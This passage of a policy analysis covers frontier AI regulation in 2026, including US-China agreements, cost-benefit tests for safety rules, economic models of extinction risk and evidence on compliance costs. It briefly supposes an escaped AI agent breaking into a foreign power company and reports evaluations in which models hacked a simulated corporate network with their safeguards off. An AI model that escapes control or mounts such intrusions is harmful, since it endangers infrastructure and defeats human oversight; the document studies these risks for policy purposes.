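On 22 September 2026, Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration rejected "any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI (ChinaTechNews, *AI regulation could boost US security and slow China, analysis says*, 2026). The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were due to brief the Security Council on AI the next day. Leaders of more than 20 mostly European countries had already called for binding safety measures, but neither the United States nor China backed the call (Roytburg, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*, 2026). Trump opposed global rules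 again at the November summit of Pacific economies in Shenzhen (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

China sounds more willing. Its UN ambassador, Fu Cong, called at the Security Council for "a consensus-based global governance framework". But consensus would let China block any inspection it disliked, and its refusal to back binding measures suggests that it wants to keep that option.

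At home, China has some of the strictest AI rules in the world. ChinaTechNews dates the first major set to 2021, and rules on generative AI followed in 2023. Before a company offers the Chinese public a chatbot that could influence opinion, it must complete a security assessment and register its algorithm with the internet regulator. This is closer to licensing than any American law. But the rules mainly govern what people read, including whether it fits the Communist Party's values, and they do not cover research models the public never uses. They show that Beijing can stop a product, but they are weak evidence that it tests well for whether a model could help create pathogens or escape human control.

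The EU is again seeking a global pact now that the US midterm elections have weakened Trump, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk cites. Its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, is pursuing the pact through the UN, the G7 and the G20. The United Kingdom hosted the 2023 Bletchley summit, but in 2025 it joined the United States in refusing to sign the Paris AI summit's declaration. It has concentrated on testing frontier models, which its AI Security Institute does with developers' agreement. It has less power than the EU to compel developers but probably more experience of testing models.

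### What Trump and Xi agreed

China and the United States made two agreements on AI during President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, but neither accepted a limit on its models. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that they would set up a channel to notify each other of AI incidents and hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits in November. The Associated Press found no major breakthrough in the summit as a whole in *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

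In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to share ways of testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After the leaders met in Shenzhen, he said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). This promise would be very hard to verify, because a person who approves every AI recommendation within seconds would still count as involved.

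If an American lab's escaped agent broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing might take it for an attack. A quick warning through the incident channel could prevent retaliation. But two days before the Shenzhen meeting, officials had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Each government also has a reason to stay silent, since a warning could reveal what its best models can do. In *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (2026), Kelly, Mishra and Murphy argue for regular contact before an emergency. Officials who already know each other are more likely to believe a warning.

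### Slow treaties and unequal votes

International rules take years to agree on. Even the EU, which has a parliament and courts to settle disputes, needed more than five years to get from a proposal in April 2021 to enforceable duties on frontier models. ChatGPT appeared halfway through the negotiations, and lawmakers had to add most of the rules on general-purpose models late. Negotiators finished the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1992 after more than a decade of talks, and it took effect only in 1997.

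The United States and China could set rules faster by themselves, because most frontier labs are in one country or the other, but everyone else would have to live with rules they had no part in writing. The 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was a similar bargain, in which five countries could keep their weapons while the others promised not to build any. India refused to sign, partly because it thought this was unfair. An AI treaty that allowed only existing leaders to train the largest models would invite the same objection, and countries without labs would want something in return, such as guaranteed access to the models.

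### Models that another government can switch off

Access is already a problem for American allies. Chatham House notes that Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos in early June, but the EU lost it days later when Washington imposed export controls. Although European law can bar a model from Europe, it cannot require the United States to allow its export.

The same dependence could weaken European enforcement. The June controls on foreign nationals also applied to the AI Office's testers. If the United States applied such controls while the EU was investigating a model, the developer might have to break one government's law to obey the other's.

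A country can protect itself by running open-weight models on its own computers, where no foreign government can switch them off. The best of these models are less capable than the leading closed ones, and many are Chinese. They also create a safety problem, because nobody can recall a dangerous model once its weights are public.

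## How to weigh a rule's cost against the risk it reduces

Whoever sets the rules, from a state legislature to an international inspectorate, has to decide how much safety is worth paying for. Economists usually answer such questions by putting everything into money. On that approach, a rule is worth having when

Δp × H > C + D + R

Δp ("delta p") is the amount by which the rule lowers the yearly probability of a harm, and H is the size of that harm. C is the yearly cost of compliance, including officials' salaries and developers' tests, security and paperwork. D is the value people lose because the rule delays or prevents useful products. R is the expected harm from any new danger the rule creates. For instance, strict rules for closed models might push some users towards open-weight models that nobody monitors.

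A rule's cost and the risk it reduces are both measured against what would happen without the rule. If a lab would test for biological weapons risks anyway, a law requiring the test adds little cost and reduces little risk, except that the lab can no longer drop the test when it falls behind a rival.

Deaths have to be counted in dollars, like property damage, to be compared with a rule's cost. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) notes that US agencies routinely value a prevented death at about $10 million. The figure reflects what people pay to avoid small risks. If 1,000 people would each pay $10,000 to remove a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent an average of one death. At that rate, a disaster that killed 50 people would count as a $500 million loss. A pandemic that killed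 1.3 million Americans, as Covid-19 did, would count as a $13 trillion loss, not including damage to the economy.

### A break-even example

Suppose a rule costs $500 million a year and causes no delay or new danger. It breaks even if it prevents one $1 billion disaster every two years, or if it cuts the yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster by 0.05 percentage points, such as from 0.1% to 0.05%.

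Suppose the rule also delays one major model a year by 30 days. If users would gain $24 billion a year by switching to it from the older model, the delay costs them about $2 billion, four times the cost of compliance. Delaying four such models a year would cost about $8 billion.

| | Yearly cost | $1 billion disasters the rule must prevent | Or the cut it must make in the yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster |
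|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | $0.5 billion | One every two years | 1 in 2,000 |
| One 30-day delay a year | $2.5 billion | Five every two years | 1 in 400 |
| Four 30-day delays a year | $8.5 billion | 17 every two years | About 1 in 120 |

The $24 billion is invented, but it shows why a short delay to a widely used product can matter more than a lot of paperwork. Delay can also increase Δp if organisations use the time to repair their software.

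If a rule creates a new danger, it must also reduce the original risk by more to be worthwhile. Suppose the rule with no delay pushed enough people to unmonitored models to add a 1 in 5,000 yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster. R would then be $200 million, and the rule would have to cut the original risk by about 1 in 1,400.

The risk is usually the hardest number to estimate. A rule that halves the yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster is worth $5 billion a year if that chance starts at 1 in 100, but only $50 million if it starts at 1 in 10,000. Two officials who agree that the rule would halve the chance could therefore still disagree about whether to adopt it, because they estimate the starting chance differently.

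Officials can make some progress by working backwards from a rule's cost to the level of risk that would justify it. Suppose a rule costs $2.5 billion a year and would halve the chance of a $1 trillion disaster. It is worth having only if that chance would be above 1 in 200 a year without the rule. Officials can then argue about whether the chance is that high, which is easier than arguing about whether AI is dangerous.

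### The benefit test in the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would put a version of this comparison into law. Under the July text from the U.S. House of Representatives, a developer's safeguards are adequate if they ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. IVOs would apply this benchmark to the largest developers.

The benchmark compares a model's total benefits with its total risk, whereas the formula above measures what a particular safeguard would change. Suppose a model brings $100 billion a year in benefits and has a 1 in 20 yearly chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. Its expected loss is $50 billion a year, so it passes. A further safeguard that cost $1 billion and cut the chance to 1 in 100 would prevent $40 billion in expected losses a year, making it well worth its cost. But the bill has IVOs recommend the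 corrections needed to reach the benchmark, which this model already meets. The Under Secretary could address this by making the safeguard a minimum requirement for every safety framework.

The bill also does not specify what to compare the model with. If an older, safer model would provide $95 billion of the same benefits, the new one adds only $5 billion, and accepting a $50 billion expected loss for it looks absurd. An IVO that counted the full $100 billion would conclude that the benefits exceed the loss. The bill does not distinguish between the people who benefit and the people at risk, although a company's customers and shareholders receive most of the benefits and people who never use the model share the danger.

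No single party has all the information needed for the calculation. The developer knows its models best but has a reason to overstate their benefits. Intelligence agencies know more about who might misuse the models. An IVO would have to estimate benefits across the whole economy and the probability of events that have never happened.

Each IVO would propose its own methods, so two licensed IVOs could value a death differently, or count different benefits, and disagree about the same model. The Under Secretary could prevent this by publishing standard values, as other agencies do for road safety and pollution.

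Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill leaves AI companies to weigh the costs and benefits of releasing a high-risk model. IVOs would check the largest companies' judgement, but perhaps only months after a release. A developer could release a model in February and learn in June that its IVO disagreed.

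As the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan summarises it, the test for emergency orders does not mention benefits, so the Secretary could stop a model that an IVO had just approved. Leaving benefits out makes sense when there is no time for a full calculation, but it could also let an official ignore the harm an order does to hospitals or software defenders.

A better way to estimate the risks would help whoever does the calculation. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that analysts cannot assign probabilities to disasters they have not thought of. It proposes that one group write detailed scenarios, including what causes each disaster and what could stop it, and that a separate group estimate the likelihood and damage. Separating the groups should make it harder for people to inflate the odds of their own scenarios. The method still relies on judgement, and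 the paper accepts that it cannot remove the deepest uncertainty.

Prediction markets, in which people bet on future events, might provide another estimate of a risk. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) suggests that they could help a government set insurance premiums, but says considerable work remains. They would be least useful for estimating the risk of human extinction, because nobody could collect on a bet that it would happen.

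### Evidence on the size of the risks

Hacking is the danger with the strongest recent evidence. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported tests on the institute's hardest simulated company network, which had strong security and no planted way in. Both OpenAI models broke into the network in every completed run without human help. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. No model had beaten even the institute's simulation of a small, weakly defended network until April.

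GPT-6.2 Astra hacked the network in all 12 of its runs, and the quickest took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). If the model's true success rate on that network were below about 78%, it would have had less than about a 5% chance of succeeding every time (0.78^12 ≈ 0.05). But the testers had switched off the model's safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the model a head start.

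The results show that a skilled attack can now be very cheap if someone gets past the safeguards. They don't measure how likely that is or how much damage would follow, and Δp depends on both. Even without those estimates, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience now, according to Constantin (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

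The best experiment on biology, by contrast, found no clear benefit from AI help. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), by Hong and colleagues, reports a trial that randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory with or without help from AI models. About 5% of those with AI completed the core set of tasks, compared with about 7% of those who had only the internet, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

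So few people in either group finished that the trial could have missed a real effect. The researchers pooled the results of individual tasks and estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from about a quarter less likely to more than twice as likely. The trial also used models from mid-2025 and participants with little training. It is good evidence that those models did not give beginners the skills of a virologist, but weak evidence about what a late-2026 model could do for someone with a biology degree.

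Estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI are only opinions. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 researchers who had published in leading AI outlets. Their median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded, and the mean was above 10%. Most of the researchers contacted did not reply, and those who worry about AI may have been more likely to do so.

A 2022 forecasting tournament produced lower estimates. The median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median "superforecaster", a person with an excellent record of predicting world events, put it at 0.38%. The two groups exchanged arguments for months, but their estimates barely converged.

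Winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, disagree about how serious a threat AI poses to humanity. Geoffrey Hinton left Google so that he could speak openly about the threat, while Yann LeCun and Richard Sutton have called such fears overblown (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*).

Both the survey and the tournament predate the hacking results of 2026, so the forecasters might answer differently now. A government that waited for them to agree would probably never act, but it should not treat any one of these numbers as a measurement.

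### How much to spend on reducing the risk

Economists have modeled which policies make sense under different assumptions about the risk. Jones begins with Covid-19. Americans gave up nearly 4% of a year's output to limit a disease that killed about 0.3% of the people it threatened. If preventing a death is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of dying is worth $100,000, which is more than yearly US output per person (about $85,000).

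In his model, people divide their income between consumption and reducing a one-time risk of extinction at the end of a decade. His main case assumes that:

- the risk is 1% if nobody spends anything;
- spending can remove at most half of that risk;
- a full year's national output would remove half of the removable part.

The best choice is then to spend 15.8% of national output every year for ten years, which would cut the risk from 1% to 0.67%. This calculation counts only the lives of people alive today. If people also cared about a future generation as large as the present one, the best share to spend would rise to 29.5%.

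Jones then ran the model 10 million times with different assumptions, including risks between 0% and 2%. On average, the best level of spending was 8.1% of output, and in 65% of the runs it was at least 1%, or about $290 billion a year for the United States. But in a third of the runs, the best amount was zero.

Spending isn't worthwhile if the risk is tiny or if money does little to reduce it. Under Jones's other assumptions, it becomes worthwhile only when the risk over the decade exceeds roughly 0.3%. The superforecasters estimated a 0.38% risk over the rest of the century. If that risk were spread evenly, it would be about 0.05% per decade, and people in this model who cared only about themselves would spend nothing. With the surveyed researchers' estimate of 5%, they would spend a great deal if even a fifth of the risk fell in the next ten years.

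A $500 million rule is tiny next to $290 billion, but a rule that produced only paperwork would not be worth its cost, however large the danger. Jones assumes that spending reduces risk, without evidence about which kinds of spending do. Jones also takes a value of life estimated from small, everyday risks and applies it to the death of everyone, which is a large extrapolation.

### How much risk growth could justify

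Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, considers the more drastic choice of how long to keep using a technology that could make everyone rich or kill everyone. He supposes that AI raises economic growth to 10% a year and that each year of use carries a 1% chance of extinction. He calls the risk figures "completely made up" and uses them to show how the answer changes.

In the model, people should continue with AI as long as a year of life is worth less than g/δ times average yearly consumption, where g is the growth rate and δ is the yearly risk. With growth of 10% and a risk of 1%, g/δ is 10. A year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000, or roughly six times average consumption, so people should continue until they are rich enough to value it at ten times.

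How long they should continue depends on how much extra wealth improves wellbeing. If each doubling of consumption brings the same gain in wellbeing, they should continue for 40 years. Consumption would rise 55-fold, and humanity would face a one in three chance of extinction over that time. If the gains shrink faster and wellbeing has an upper limit, as economists commonly assume, they should stop after about four and a half years, with a total extinction risk of 4%.

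At a yearly risk of 2%, g/δ falls to 5, which is already below 6, so people should stop at once in both cases. Nobody knows the yearly risk, yet this small change in it cuts the period of use from 40 years to zero.

Longer lives could justify more risk than higher incomes, because rich people gain little from buying more but a lot from living another decade. In slides from July 2025, Jones puts the acceptable risk of extinction at about 25% if AI halved death rates, even if wellbeing has an upper limit. Someone who thinks AI will cure most diseases can therefore reasonably accept risks that someone who expects only cheaper software would reject. Poorer people also have more to gain from growth, so they might accept more risk than the people who run AI labs.

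### Adopting AI slowly while learning about it

Jones's models leave out the chance to wait and learn. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) study an economy in which each industry can switch from an old technology to a faster-growing but possibly harmful one. Nobody knows at the start whether the new technology will lead to a disaster. If it does, some of the industries that adopted it cannot switch back.

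In their example, the technology has a 20% chance of being dangerous. If it is, the disaster arrives after 20 years on average. Half the industries using the technology are then stuck with it, and the yearly damage is one to five times their output. Each year without a disaster lowers the estimated chance that one will ever come, from 20% at the start to about 13% after ten years and about 3% after 40.

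The best policy is to start using the new technology in the industries where a disaster would do the least damage, and add the others as confidence grows. Full adoption should then take about 40 years if the new technology grows 2.6% a year and the old one 2%, or almost 60 years if the new one grows 3.8%.

In the model, a better technology should spread more slowly. Under the model's assumptions, a more capable technology also does more damage when people misuse it, and a short delay gives up little compared with a long and prosperous future. If the possible damage is small, the result reverses and faster growth justifies faster adoption.

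Left alone, companies adopt AI too quickly because they ignore some of the harm to other people. Acemoglu and Lensman would tax AI more heavily in industries where it could do more damage, or keep it out of the most dangerous industries until the risk looks low enough. Their argument supports stricter rules for AI in power grids than in video games. It is less useful for frontier safety rules, since a model can help someone work on a pathogen whatever industry its developer intended it for.

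The 40- and 60-year figures depend on society learning at the same speed whether or not it uses the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman accept that early use might teach people more, or might increase the danger. They also accept that faster adoption may be best if rules can prevent misuse directly.

### Testing before a wider release

In Guerreiro and colleagues' model, people learn by using AI, and a developer can release a system to everyone or first try it on a limited number of users. Developers are more optimistic than the public about the harm a system might cause, and the regulator cannot tell how optimistic each developer is.

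This disagreement weakens liability even if the developer can afford to pay. Suppose a release would bring $4 billion in benefits, and the public expects $10 billion in harm while the developer sincerely expects $1 billion. The developer would still release the product even if it had to pay for all the harm. The regulator could charge for the expected harm in advance, but the right charge depends on what the developer believes, and the developer would pretend to be more worried than it was to pay less.

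A limit on users avoids the problem. The regulator allows a full release when uncertainty is low and a trial of limited size when it is high, then uses the trial's results to approve or withdraw the product. In the model, this produces the best possible outcome without requiring the regulator to find out what the developer thinks. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos in April 2026 as a real example, though that restriction was voluntary.

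The result should carry only moderate weight. In a 2023 version of the paper, Guerreiro and colleagues concluded that neither testing nor regulatory approval was enough, and that mandatory testing combined with liability came close to the best outcome. The later result also measures success against the regulator's beliefs about the risk, so if those beliefs are wrong, a policy can succeed by that measure and still be too strict or too lax.

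A small trial may also miss the dangers that frontier rules target. If one user in a million wanted to build a biological weapon, a trial with 10,000 users would have only about a 1% chance of including such a person. Trials are better at finding common problems, such as bad medical advice. To find rare misuse, developers need expert testers who try to make the model cause harm.

### Precaution and its own risks

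All of these calculations need at least a rough probability. The precautionary principle is an older answer for cases where nobody has one. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed not to use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures when the environment faces serious or irreversible damage. Regulators who follow this version still have to consider cost. Stronger versions would block an activity until its supporters prove it safe, and no developer can prove that a frontier model will never contribute to a catastrophe.

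The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who later ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations, argued against the strong version of the precautionary principle in *Laws of Fear* (2005). He reasoned that every option carries some risk, so a principle that forbids risky choices also forbids caution. In his view, the principle seems to give clear advice only because people notice some dangers and overlook others. A ban on a frontier model might prevent a cyberattack, but it might also leave thousands of software flaws unrepaired for attackers to find by other means.

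Nuclear power is a common example. *Radical Optionality* notes that heavy regulation of nuclear energy arguably had disastrous economic and environmental results, because countries missed the chance to generate cheap, clean power. Countries burned coal instead, and the people killed by its smoke were hard to identify, like patients who miss out on a delayed drug.

The strong version fails even if we assign an enormous value to human survival. At $10 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3.4 quadrillion. A rule costing $500 million a year would then break even if it cut the yearly chance of extinction by about 1 in 7 million. Nobody could tell such a rule from one that did nothing, or from one that increased the danger by the same amount. Supporters of a rule need to explain how it would reduce the risk, because the size of the stakes alone would justify almost any rule.

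Sunstein supported a narrow form of precaution for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. It calls for reasonable steps against the worst outcome, unless those steps impose comparable dangers or extreme costs. Mandatory containment of unreleased models fits this principle well, but a permanent ban on frontier AI fits much less well because it could lead to deaths on a similar scale if AI would have cured major diseases.

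Irreversible harm adds a reason to wait that a simple comparison of benefits and risks leaves out. Suppose a developer wants to publish the weights of a model worth $30 billion to the public, and there is a 2% chance that a hidden flaw will lead to a $1 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $20 billion, so immediate release has an expected value of $10 billion and passes that comparison. Suppose also that three months of testing would cost $3 billion in lost benefits and would certainly reveal the flaw if it existed. Testing first would then have an expected value of $26.4 billion (98% of $30 billion, minus $3 billion), compared with $10 billion for immediate release.

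Suppose instead that the model stayed on the developer's own servers, and the developer could withdraw it quickly enough to limit the damage to $50 billion. Immediate release would then be worth about $28 billion, slightly more than testing first. A delay that is worthwhile for an open-weight model can therefore be wasteful for an equally capable closed one.

Delay can be irreversible too, if a patient dies while waiting for a treatment that the model would have helped to find.

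## What safety rules cost in innovation

A safety rule can slow innovation in four ways. Developers spend money and staff time on compliance, they release products later, they abandon projects or never start them, and small companies stay out of the market because they cannot afford to meet the rule.

The three state laws mainly create compliance work. They require documents and reports but no official approval, and they exempt companies with revenue below $500 million from the heaviest duties. Pre-release review, licensing and emergency orders are more likely to cause delays, and could discourage projects if developers cannot predict what officials will allow.

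### Paperwork and staff

No public estimate of SB 53's cost to developers appears to exist. A fiscal analysis from the California Legislature lists costs to the state, such as enforcing whistleblower protections.

In *Why New York’s New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, Rinehart (2025) asked several chatbots to read the June 2025 version of New York's RAISE Act and estimate how many hours a frontier developer would need to comply. Their rough estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 in each later year. The final law dropped that version's audits, so it may require less work.

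An official California study of other rules used a wage of about $100 an hour for lawyers. At that rate, 2,810 hours would cost about $283,000, or roughly 0.06% of $500 million, the lowest revenue at which the heaviest duties apply. Even at $1,000 an hour, the cost would be $2.8 million, or 0.6%.

Official estimates of compliance work can be poor, and chatbots' guesses are weak evidence too. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) discusses a proposed federal rule that would have required developers of advanced models to send the Commerce Department quarterly reports. Officials expected this to take 5,000 hours a year across up to 15 companies, or 333 hours each. Industry groups said that was far too low, and three chatbots estimated 280 to 1,140 hours for the first year. Rinehart also cites a 2018 review by Congress's auditors, which found that one agency had underestimated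 a paperwork burden by as much as $270 million and another had overestimated one by more than 12 million hours.

The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated compliance costs from salaries, expert interviews and costs in other regulated industries. It assumed a developer would need five extra staff for at least three months per model, an outside evaluation, technical documentation and a quality management system.

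| Training computation | Investment in the model | Compliance cost | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 operations | €61 million | €0.8 million | 1.34% |
| 10^25 operations | €234 million | €1.0 million | 0.42% |
| 10^26 operations | €1,993 million | €1.4 million | 0.07% |

The Future Society was arguing for stricter rules at the time, and it based its figures on the European Parliament's draft, not the final law. Its percentages look small partly because it counts chip purchases as an investment in a single model. *SB 53 FAQs* puts the cost of a training run above California's threshold in the high tens of millions of dollars, and €1.4 million is closer to 2% of that than to 0.07%. It is only about 0.3% of the revenue of the smallest company with the full set of duties.

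Some much larger figures in the debate concern other laws. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites an estimate that complying with the EU AI Act could make up 17% of an AI system's cost. That estimate dates from 2021, before lawmakers added the rules on general-purpose models. Crenshaw, of the US Chamber of Commerce, cites a projection that Colorado's AI law will cost the state 40,000 jobs and $7 billion in output, but that law applies to ordinary businesses that use AI in decisions such as hiring.

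Rules like Colorado's can be expensive because they cover so many companies, whereas frontier laws cover only a handful. California's official study estimated that a privacy risk assessment would cost only $6,768 per company in the first year, but $354 million in total if all 52,326 businesses under the state's privacy law had to do one.

Some of those companies already do much of what the laws require. According to Lawfare, SB 53 formalises practices that a few developers, such as Anthropic, follow voluntarily. The law adds less work for them than the total hours suggest. It adds more for a company that had published little about its safety tests. Some of the work recurs: Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* lists yearly framework updates and quarterly summaries for regulators among the duties. Europe's code of practice is more demanding, but Brundage, in *Feedback on the Second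 Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, judged that big companies could mostly comply with even its most intensive requirements.

All these estimates leave out computing power, which may be the most expensive part of safety. OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing costs. On a computing budget of $1 billion, that would be $200 million, about 700 times the $283,000 estimate for RAISE. OpenAI adopted this monitoring voluntarily, but a law that required something similar from every developer would use computing power that could otherwise train models or serve customers.

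### Delays, abandoned projects and small entrants

A delay slows progress less if the developer can keep working while it waits. Suppose a lab releases a model every six months and a government review holds each one back for a month. If the lab can work on the next model during the review, customers get each model a month later, but progress is as fast as before. If it has to wait, it releases a model every seven months, or 12 in seven years instead of 14.

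The White House's August framework could have some of the second effect, because it limits employees' access to a model under review.

Abandoned projects are the hardest effect of safety rules to measure because they leave little evidence. A large developer is unlikely to give up a frontier model to save a few million dollars in compliance costs, but it might drop a specialised biology model that would earn little and attract a lot of scrutiny, or decide against publishing a model's weights. Vague rules make such decisions more likely because developers cannot budget for requirements they do not understand.

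By The Future Society's figures, compliance takes up about 19 times as large a share of the budget for the smallest model in the table as for the largest, which is why small developers worry about fixed costs. SB 53's revenue threshold spares small companies most of that burden, but a different threshold might not.

In October, David Sacks complained that Anthropic's draft bill treated models trained with more than 10^25 operations as frontier models and would eventually affect far smaller start-ups, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He has a point about the threshold, because if a run of 10^26 operations costs $80 million, one of 10^25 costs about $8 million at the same prices, which a well-funded start-up can afford. As computing gets cheaper, more companies will cross any fixed computing threshold. A revenue threshold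 like California's would largely solve this problem.

### French companies with 49 employees

Some of the best evidence that rules can discourage innovation comes from French labour law. A company that reaches 50 employees must set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of payroll, create a health and safety committee and appoint a union representative, among other duties.

In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen found that the share of companies that innovate drops sharply just below the threshold of 50 employees. Those companies might have differed from others in some unrelated way, so the economists also looked at how companies responded when demand grew in their export markets. Companies generally innovated more, but those just below the threshold responded much less.

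The economists then fitted a model of the economy to these data. They estimate that the rules act like a 2.6% tax on profits and reduce innovation by 5.7%, enough to lower yearly growth from 1.7% to 1.6%. The decline was limited to patents for small improvements. A company that expects a breakthrough has good reason to grow well past the threshold, while one that expects a minor improvement may not find it worth taking on the new obligations.

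SB 53 creates a similar step at $500 million in revenue, but AI companies have much less reason to stay below it. A company with $490 million in revenue that could grow by 50% in a year would give up $245 million in sales to avoid perhaps $3 million in compliance costs. The French duties also cost more as payroll grows, while the cost of writing a safety framework is mostly fixed.

Developers could avoid a computing threshold more easily by training a slightly smaller model. This would make little difference to the leading labs if their models are far above the threshold, but it could affect a start-up deciding whether to cross it. The French estimate of 5.7% is therefore a poor guide to SB 53's effect on innovation, though it does give lawmakers a good reason not to set a threshold at a level where many small companies are growing.

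### Apps after Europe's privacy law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, is a more dramatic example. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Janßen, Kesler and colleagues studied 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They report that the law drove out about a third of available apps and that the rate of new releases fell by 47.2%. They estimate that consumers would eventually lose 32% of the benefit they get from apps.

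Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that Google had caused much of the drop by removing outdated and low-quality apps from its store. More than 116,000 apps disappeared on one day in March, well before the law took effect. Apple's store had no similar collapse, with the number of apps falling by about 8% before the law and about 10% in the quarters afterwards.

This criticism makes the figure of one third unreliable as a measure of the law's effect. Janßen and colleagues' October 2019 survey of 650 German app developers is more reliable. One in seven had removed an app because of new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. The survey missed developers who had left the business, so the effect may look too small, but respondents who disliked the law may also have blamed it for other problems.

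The GDPR applied to hobbyists as well as to Google, and it restricted the targeted advertising that paid for many apps. SB 53 does neither, so the app figures do not apply to it. But AI rules could still do harm in the same way. Developers could not tell in advance which apps would succeed, so the number of new apps that became popular fell nearly as much as the total. If a rule kept half of all AI start-ups from launching, the public might likewise lose about half of the successful ones.

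### Drug approval

Drug approval is a better guide to how much licensing might slow innovation. After the thalidomide disaster, Congress passed a law in 1962 that required companies to prove a drug worked before selling it. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman calculated that the number of new drugs had fallen from about 42 a year to about 16 after the law passed, and he blamed the law.

In 1978 Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Thomas compared the United States with Britain, which had looser drug rules. During the 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. The British decline shows that something other than the American law was making new drugs harder to find, but the law probably made the American decline considerably worse. A count of new drugs exaggerates the loss if some of the missing drugs would not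 have worked.

Regulators can reduce delay without lowering the standard of proof. Under a 1992 law, drug companies began paying fees that let the US Food and Drug Administration hire more reviewers, and typical review times fell from about two years to about one. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites this reform to argue that drug regulation requires less sacrifice than people assume. But the fees came with review deadlines, and in 2008 the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later, though the agency disputed their data.

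The drug evidence has little bearing on SB 53, which doesn't require anyone to approve a model. It is more relevant to a government review by an office as small as CAISI, where having too few testers could cause long waits or rushed decisions. AI reviews should still be much shorter than drug trials, because testers can run a model thousands of times in a day, while doctors may have to wait years to see how a drug affects patients.

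### Nuclear power

The cost of building American nuclear plants rose steeply in the 1970s and 1980s. A 2020 study by Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues found that indirect expenses, such as supervising workers, caused more than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987. It also found that safety rules, which critics of regulation often blame for the rising costs, explained only part of the later increase in the cost of containment buildings, the thick shells around reactors.

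Other countries had safety rules too, but in 2016 Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus found that costs rose much less in many of them, and fell in some countries and periods. One problem in the United States was that regulators changed requirements while plants were under construction, so builders had to redo finished work.

AI developers can adapt to new rules more cheaply than reactor builders can. Anthropic added a new filter to Fable 5 within weeks, whereas changing a half-built reactor can take years. But a new rule on training data or computing could still be very expensive if it came halfway through a large training run. The nuclear example therefore supports keeping rules stable more than it supports making them weak.

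### How rules can help innovation

In the 1990s the business scholar Michael Porter argued that well-designed environmental rules can lead companies to innovations that more than pay for the cost of compliance. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* applies his argument to AI and cites an analysis of 58 international studies in which environmental rules consistently encouraged innovation.

The evidence on whether regulation spurs innovation is mixed. In 1997 Adam Jaffe and Karen Palmer found that American industries with higher pollution-control costs later spent more on research, but found little sign that those industries produced more patents. A rule can also redirect research without increasing it. After the June suspension, Anthropic's engineers worked on a better safety filter when they might otherwise have been improving the model. That is a gain if the filter prevents serious harm, even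 though it takes engineers' time.

The best argument that safety rules help innovation is that they can prevent an accident that would lead to much harsher rules. After the two 737 MAX crashes, American regulators grounded the plane for 20 months, and the crisis cost Boeing about $20 billion, far more than stricter certification would have. An accident can also hurt companies that had nothing to do with it. In 2010 Germany extended the lives of its nuclear plants, but after the Fukushima disaster in Japan the next year, it decided to close them all.

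Suppose a major AI disaster would lead governments to halt frontier releases for a year, and the chance of such a disaster is 5% a year. A rule that halved that chance would prevent about nine days of halted releases a year on average (2.5% of 365). If the rule held up releases for less than nine days a year, developers would release more with it than without it. This holds only if the rule makes a disaster less likely, and a requirement to publish documents may not do that by itself.

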